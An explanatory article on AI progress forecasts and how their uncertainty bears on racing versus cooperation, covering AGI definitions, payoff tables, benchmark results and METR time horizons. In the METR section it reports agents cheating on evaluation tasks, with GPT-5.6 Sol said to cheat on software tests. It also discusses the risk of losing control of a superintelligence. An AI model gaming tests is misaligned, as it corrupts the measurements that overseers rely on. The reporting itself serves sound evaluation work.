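# Forecasting the pace of AI progress, and what its uncertainty means for racing and cooperation

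## What is being forecast, and what do racing and cooperating mean?

AI forecasting means estimating how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) systems will improve and when they will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most of the mental work people now do. Companies and governments have to choose how fast to develop AI without knowing these answers. A company that spends an extra six months on safety testing may fall behind a rival while guarding against a danger that is still twenty years away. If it skips the testing, the next system it builds may be the dangerous one. Putting off the decision doesn't help, because continuing at the present speed is also a choice.

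In 2026 the people making this choice disagree in public. President Donald Trump has stressed the importance of beating China in the AI race, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing down, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr relayed.

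Talk of an AI race is older than the current systems. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of global leadership by 2030 (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019). In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the rhetoric of a race and an actual race as two sources of risk. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that states would come into conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that many AI companies would prefer to build safer systems than competition allows. This makes safety a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if they all took care, but each expects to do better by hurrying.

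### What a forecast date refers to

Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do, not in how widely people use them. Widespread use can come many years after a capability does, so forecasters have to tell survey respondents which one they mean. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

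Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. The computer scientist Shane Legg suggested the term in 2001, unaware that an earlier writer had used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). There is still no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for it with ten equally weighted groups of mental abilities. Other forecasters count the jobs or tasks AI can do. Researchers also disagree about AGI when they share a definition. In a small poll of 103 researchers using the same definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

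The choice of definition can move a date by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This gap is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes a similar gap in the previous survey to the fact that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the definition AI Impacts gave respondents requires only that machines *could be built* to do the work. AI Impacts is unsure of the cause and suspects that definitions and question wording account for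 part of the gap.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher threshold than AGI, and the difference matters for races between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case developing it first would matter less. The argument that the first country to develop the technology could dominate all others militarily is much clearer for superintelligence.

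In AI forecasting, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Summarizing this as "he expects AGI in 2034" omits most of the distribution, including the 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045. He forecasts use separately from capability, giving a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do them.

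A hazard rate expresses the same uncertainty as the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, the expected wait is about ten years (1 divided by 0.10). AGI is then more likely than not to arrive within seven years, but there is a 35% chance that ten years pass without it. Because the hazard is constant, the expected wait is still ten years after five years with no AGI. Alexander's three dates imply a hazard of roughly 6% a year between 2027 and 2045.

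### Four separate uncertainties

A timeline forecasts only the arrival date. A developer deciding how fast to move also doesn't know how fast progress will be before then, how close its rivals are, or how dangerous the systems will be. Someone can be confident about one of these unknowns while having no idea about another.

An early arrival date may lead a developer either to hurry so as not to finish second, or to slow down at once because safety researchers have so little time left.

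The speed of progress on the way matters because a sudden jump in ability could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, while steady progress gives rivals and regulators time to respond. (A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, usually in months.) *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. That is decent evidence about ordinary office work in those years, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews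 with 25 leading researchers on that question. They agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

A rival's position matters because a developer a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety, while one a week ahead probably feels it can't. Nobody sees a rival's position clearly, and specialists disagree about whether that is the main problem. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk is a long period in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners.

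The value of winning depends on how dangerous the systems are, since a developer that finishes first and then loses control of its system has gained very little. Estimates of the danger vary widely. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median on TVW as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", although the question also covered loss of power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read. A study by MIT FutureTech used a lower threshold for catastrophe, which was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm.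 Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to reach that threshold on current trajectories, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports, and they ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that weighs two of these unknowns against each other without using an arrival date for superintelligence. In it, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds and a 20% chance that China builds one if the US holds back, and it regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous. Holding back is then riskier, so a government that cares above all about its own survival will build. If its estimate of losing control rises to 30% and nothing else changes, it should hold back.

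### Racing, pacing and cooperating

Racing means developing as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, sacrificing some safety to do so. The reward depends on the first-mover advantage, which is the difference in value between developing a technology first and developing it second. Askell and colleagues don't assume this advantage is large, as people often do, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and faces a better-known market and clearer regulation. In some industries, these benefits have outweighed those of being first. The same researchers also doubt that an AI race must have an end point. It may be a permanent contest to stay ahead, in which the pressure to hurry returns whenever the gap narrows.

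Pacing means deliberately limiting capability progress to a speed that safety work can match. A developer can pace alone, but it loses ground to its rivals if they don't do the same.

Cooperation covers a wide range of commitments. For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safe and socially beneficial development, and it can compete on everything else. Katzke and Futerman mean something far more demanding, an agreement between states not to build superintelligence, with inspections to confirm that nobody is building it. An argument that rivals can manage the first kind of cooperation doesn't show that they can manage the second.

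The mildest form of cooperation is shared safety research, which barely reduces a company's lead. Common standards are more demanding, because somebody has to check compliance. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants, and suggest that it works comparatively well because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions. Agreed limits on speed go further, and the strongest form is a moratorium, which halts some kind of development altogether. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, a commitment that doesn't fit neatly on this scale.

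Companies compete for customers, revenue and scarce researchers, under courts and regulators that can punish carelessness. Antitrust law can also hinder cooperation between them, because it restricts agreements between competitors that harm consumers. States compete for security as well as wealth, and no court or regulator above them can reliably enforce a bargain, which is why so much of the discussion of treaties is about verification. RAND, the American research organisation, describes national competition as five separate races: to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, and to manage its risks. A government that promises to "win the AI race" could be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

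### Two games between developers

Game theory can help analyze whether rivals can be careful without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The tables below show the payoffs for two AI developers, A and B, each of which either develops carefully or races. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

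In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual care to mutual racing:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gets A 12 instead of 10 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gets them 1 each when they could have had 10 each by being careful.

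A coordination game has more than one equilibrium, and being careful is best if the other developer is careful too:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a "trust dilemma". Their table fits their description only if the second player's payoff is listed first. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because neither developer wants to be the only careful one, but mutual care is now an equilibrium too.

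Only one payoff differs between the tables: what a developer gets by racing against a careful rival, which is 12 in the first and 2 in the second. A large first-mover advantage pushes that number up, and a high chance of disaster pushes it down. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence belongs in the second table, because a technology strong enough to defeat any army would also raise the risk of war beforehand and of losing control afterwards. I find the weak point to be

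 the premise about beliefs: a government that considers the control problem solved will see itself in the first table, whatever the true risk is, and its rival may see the second.

Even in a coordination game, care requires some trust. Askell and colleagues state the condition in general form. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A should be careful if

*p* × (payoff when both are careful) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff when only A is careful)

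is greater than

*p* × (payoff when only A races) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff when both race).

With the numbers in the second table, A should be careful if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If the payoff for racing against a careful rival were 9.5 instead of 2, the game would still have two equilibria, but A would need to be at least two-thirds sure that B would be careful. In the first table, no value of *p* is high enough for A to be careful.

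The condition also shows what might make cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues list five changes: more trust, a larger gain when both developers are careful, a smaller loss for a developer who is careful when the other isn't, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when both race. Liability law, for example, can reduce the gain from exploiting a careful rival, because a company that rushes out an unsafe product may have to pay for the harm.

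Real developers have more than two options, and they can't always tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also interact repeatedly, which usually helps cooperation because a developer that cheats now can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore think that single-round games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. They make an exception for very rapid progress, which could leave developers with something closer to a single round and so less reason to cooperate.

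## How mature is current AI?

Developers have less reason to race if AI has little room left to improve. A developer that expects progress to level off soon can let a rival pull ahead and still reach the same level a little later. If it expects many more years of fast improvement, it has more to lose by falling behind, and more reason to worry about what it is building.

How much room is left depends on how mature the technology is, which can mean several things. A technology may be close to a limit on its performance, as large electric motors are. It may work so dependably that nobody checks it, like a lift, or have spread to almost everyone who could use it, like piped water in rich countries. In late 2026, AI's scores on difficult tests were still rising steeply, its work on whole jobs still needed checking, and fewer than a quarter of American firms used it.

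### Scores on difficult tests

One of the fastest rises in AI test scores in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar problems. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder reported that the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

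Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. This harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9% there, and 96.7% with its reasoning setting switched off, which is still far above its best result in the standard harness. Keeping track of earlier work evidently mattered more than the amount of reasoning at each move.

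Many news reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

Some of the low scores before September probably understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. Sol completed all six levels with the two memory settings switched on. But there are limits to what a helpful harness can do. In an earlier test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

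ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack.

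Progress in mathematics has been just as fast but is harder to interpret. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. The best model scored 6.25% on the day Epoch announced Tier 4 in July 2025, according to Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026.

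In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed twelve. Scores generally rose while the rankings stayed much the same, which suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer keys, as Digital Applied (2026) notes. On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88%, and Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The rise from 38% to 97.6% therefore reflects both better models and a corrected test, and shouldn't be read as a single trend. Astra's score is still impressive, because mathematicians designed the problems to be extremely hard.

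OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, but Epoch's results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest that this gave the model an unfair advantage. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. With so few problems, the difference may be due to chance, and the results don't show whether later models had an advantage.

Models eventually score near the maximum on any single test, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.

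In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress roughly doubled in speed around that time, according to two analyses by Epoch AI. One found that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since the release, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The earlier analysis split the data at April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

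The pace of progress doesn't seem to have doubled again. Epoch's straight line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives a score of 166.4 for the start of October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 that month, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place slightly above it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So the models behind September's spectacular results scored about what the existing trend predicted.

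A sudden jump on one test is compatible with steady growth in a model's ability. If most tasks on a hard test are similarly difficult, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them until it reaches that level of difficulty, then start passing many within a short time.

### Where the curve bends

Many technologies improve along an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as performance nears a limit. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, and its early part is almost identical to an exponential curve, which has no limit.

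Suppose that somebody measures a quantity once a year and gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, with an error of up to 10% in each measurement. An exponential curve that fits is

*y* = 2^*t*

where *t* is the number of years since the first measurement. A logistic curve with a ceiling of *K* and the same starting point is

*y* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)).

The table compares the exponential with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 100.

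| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 99.7 |

All three curves pass within 7% of every measurement, so the measurements aren't enough to choose between them. The highest forecast is eleven times the lowest by year 10 and more than 300 times the lowest by year 15.

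More careful fitting doesn't solve this. The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has already reached. With errors of 10%, the bend can't be detected until the quantity is about a tenth of the way to its ceiling. By then it is only a little over three years from the halfway mark, after which growth slows for good.

The ECI's straight line doesn't show where the ceiling is either. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the line would look much the same whether AI were halfway up the curve or nowhere near a ceiling. Individual benchmarks help even less. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they flatten at the top even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Astra's 97.6% leaves almost no unsolved problems in Tier 4, though plenty remain in mathematics.

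People have already mistaken smaller slowdowns in AI progress for the final plateau. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI ran it 32 times on FrontierMath. The share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every available run of every model raised the share to 57%, and he guessed that it would stay below 70% no matter how many more attempts the models made. His estimate was only for the models of the time, and it may well have been right about them. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers.

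Forecasts based on the index can mislead in similar ways. Extending the trend for models without reasoning to June 2026 would have given a forecast of about 144, but the actual record was 162. Between late April and the end of August 2026, the record rose by less than one point, when the usual pace would have added about five. The trend seemed to be fading, but Astra made up the difference in September.

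When progress from one method flattens, a new method can start another S-curve, as reasoning models did in 2024. But another method may not be ready next time, and a long run of false alarms about a plateau is weak evidence that the next alarm will also be false.

### Whole jobs

AI models score much lower on routine office work than on difficult mathematics. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result in November 2026 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, with 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. It scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing, but this combination of abilities would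 be unusual in a human employee. Even a high score is less useful to an employer if someone still has to check all the work.

Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on the organisation's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded in October that AI could not yet automate the organisation. The next round included two newer models that led the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither these two nor the other four met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but they are a useful check on the ECI because Epoch compiles both and has no obvious reason to make its own index look bad.

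Dependability is improving quickly too. OpenAI asked about 100 users for everyday tasks they wanted AI to do and criteria for judging the results. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% overall, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80% nine months later, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. OpenAI designed the test and reported the scores, so the scores need independent confirmation.

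The remaining failures of AI have become harder to describe. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly through simple errors or invented facts. When he told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. This doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the newsletter, which takes longer to test.

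Top performance is also slow and expensive. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' own index, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is far too expensive for answering a customer's email, though cheap for work that would take an expert all day.

### Spread through the economy

The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in about five years. The figure counts firms that use AI at all, so it doesn't show how much of their work AI does.

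Large companies are further along, but most of them have seen little effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

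Software should be the easiest case, because programmers took up AI early and AI is very good at code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Simple arithmetic can produce a gap like this. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If design, testing and approval take as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. (The 36% is an illustration, not an estimate from the research.)

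Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, built a general theory on gaps of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that apply them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to make use of the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however quickly the models improve. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to usefulness. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

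The benchmark results of 2026 don't refute this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon. The adoption figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, and so do Epoch's tests on its own work. If the two are right, being first matters less, as Katzke and Futerman noted about AGI whose benefits come mainly from widespread use.

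Their view is harder to defend inside the AI companies. These firms can use a new model without waiting for a product, a sales team or a cautious customer, and their staff know its weaknesses better than anyone. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI makes Anthropic's own research and development about 1.9 times as fast, thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would not slow that work. Slow diffusion also limits the benefits of AI more reliably than its dangers, since a model that can break into computer systems can do harm before most firms have adopted it.

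### LeCun's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what happens after a capability exists, but Yann LeCun doubts that the current approach can produce the capability at all. According to the French outlet Alliancy, he was still arguing in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun has given several reasons over the years. Language models learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by seeing and touching things. He thinks that human-level AI needs a world model, meaning an internal model of how the world behaves that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each step has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, and the steps are independent,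 the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With a 1% error rate, a model gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps almost never.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes. Current systems routinely do this by running their code and trying again when it fails. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop. A demonstration that a company picks for a product launch is poor evidence of how often such projects succeed, but it is enough to show that long chains of steps don't always fail.

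ARC-AGI-3 tests the claim about world models more directly, because it requires a player to explore, work out how an environment behaves, and plan. Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, their rules, and the moves to make, in order. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs for a maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements, and it checked the predictions against what happened. That is a world model in any ordinary sense, although the game worlds are tiny and perfectly regular.

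LeCun's case is stronger for tasks in the physical world, but the evidence is shifting against it there too. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. It also outperformed most AI systems designed to control robots. Simulated objects behave more predictably than real ones, so good results with real robots in unfamiliar homes would be much stronger evidence.

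Whether LeCun's claim holds up depends on what counts as a language model. Today's leading systems also learn from images and by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and they use outside tools and memory. If his claim covers all of that, the results of 2026 count heavily against his reasons for it, though no system has yet shown human-level ability in every area. If he means only systems that predict text, he may be right, but then his claim is little help in predicting what AI companies will build next. The difference affects how a developer should treat its competitors, because one that accepts the broad claim thinks its rivals are racing towards a dead end and can let them go ahead.

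## How is the speed of AI progress forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, but nobody knows how many points an AI would need to replace a programmer. Forecasters need to know roughly how far away the goal is to turn a rate of progress into a date. They use four main methods: extending a measured trend, modelling the research that drives progress, surveying experts, and pooling predictions on public platforms. Their central estimates range from 2027 to 2098, partly because they are predicting different things.

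### Extending a trend

METR measures AI against human working time, which makes it easier to place a goal such as "a month of a programmer's work" on the scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
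2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

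*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which takes its figures from METR's report, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These imply a *β* of about 0.8. By my arithmetic, GPT-5 would then have roughly a one in four chance at an eight-hour task and reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

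METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given task length a little over two doublings later, so the choice between them matters a lot for a forecast date.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task might take an employee who knows the project much less time.

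| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
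| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The first five rows are estimates METR (2026) published in January using Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. The revision is why GPT-5's horizon is longer here than on the original set. The Opus 4.6 value comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Mythos Preview value comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In March METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, so the January values aren't exactly comparable with the later ones.

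To forecast from this series, METR plots each record-setting horizon against the model's release date and fits an exponential. The main assumption is that the causes of past growth will keep producing it at the same rate. But the estimated rate depends on the start date of the data. In METR's January estimates, the doubling time is 196 days for data from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The 2024 figure was 109 days before METR revised the tasks, although most of the models were the same.

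Other estimates fall in between. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group, put the current doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at 4.5 months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and the goal is 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂(10)). The table shows how long this would take at three of these rates. The last two columns are arithmetic, not published forecasts.

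| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 17-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 21 months |

The starting point for forecasts is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1 of its task set. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

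METR has since extended its tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

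The same kind of extrapolation can look less dramatic when applied to different tasks. Mertens and colleagues evaluated AI on ordinary text-based work and project that, if recent trends persist, it will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. They count work as successful if it is of "minimally sufficient quality", which is well below what many employers want.

### Modelling the research

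A trend line doesn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up the research that produces the trend, which may be the most important factor. Some forecasters therefore model the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and the number of researchers, and how they combine. As of early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from models based on computing power were in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

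The AI Futures Project also models the automation of AI research itself. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better software. Chips and human researchers raise effective compute. As it rises, AI can do more of the coding, which speeds up research and raises effective compute even faster.

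To get a date from this loop, the forecasters must decide how capable an automated coder has to be. They originally defined this by METR's time horizon, but they disagreed about what length to require. In April Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years of human work at 80% success to one year. The record that month was 1.5 hours, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 10.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take until late 2029. His median was earlier, in mid-2028, because the model allows progress to accelerate.

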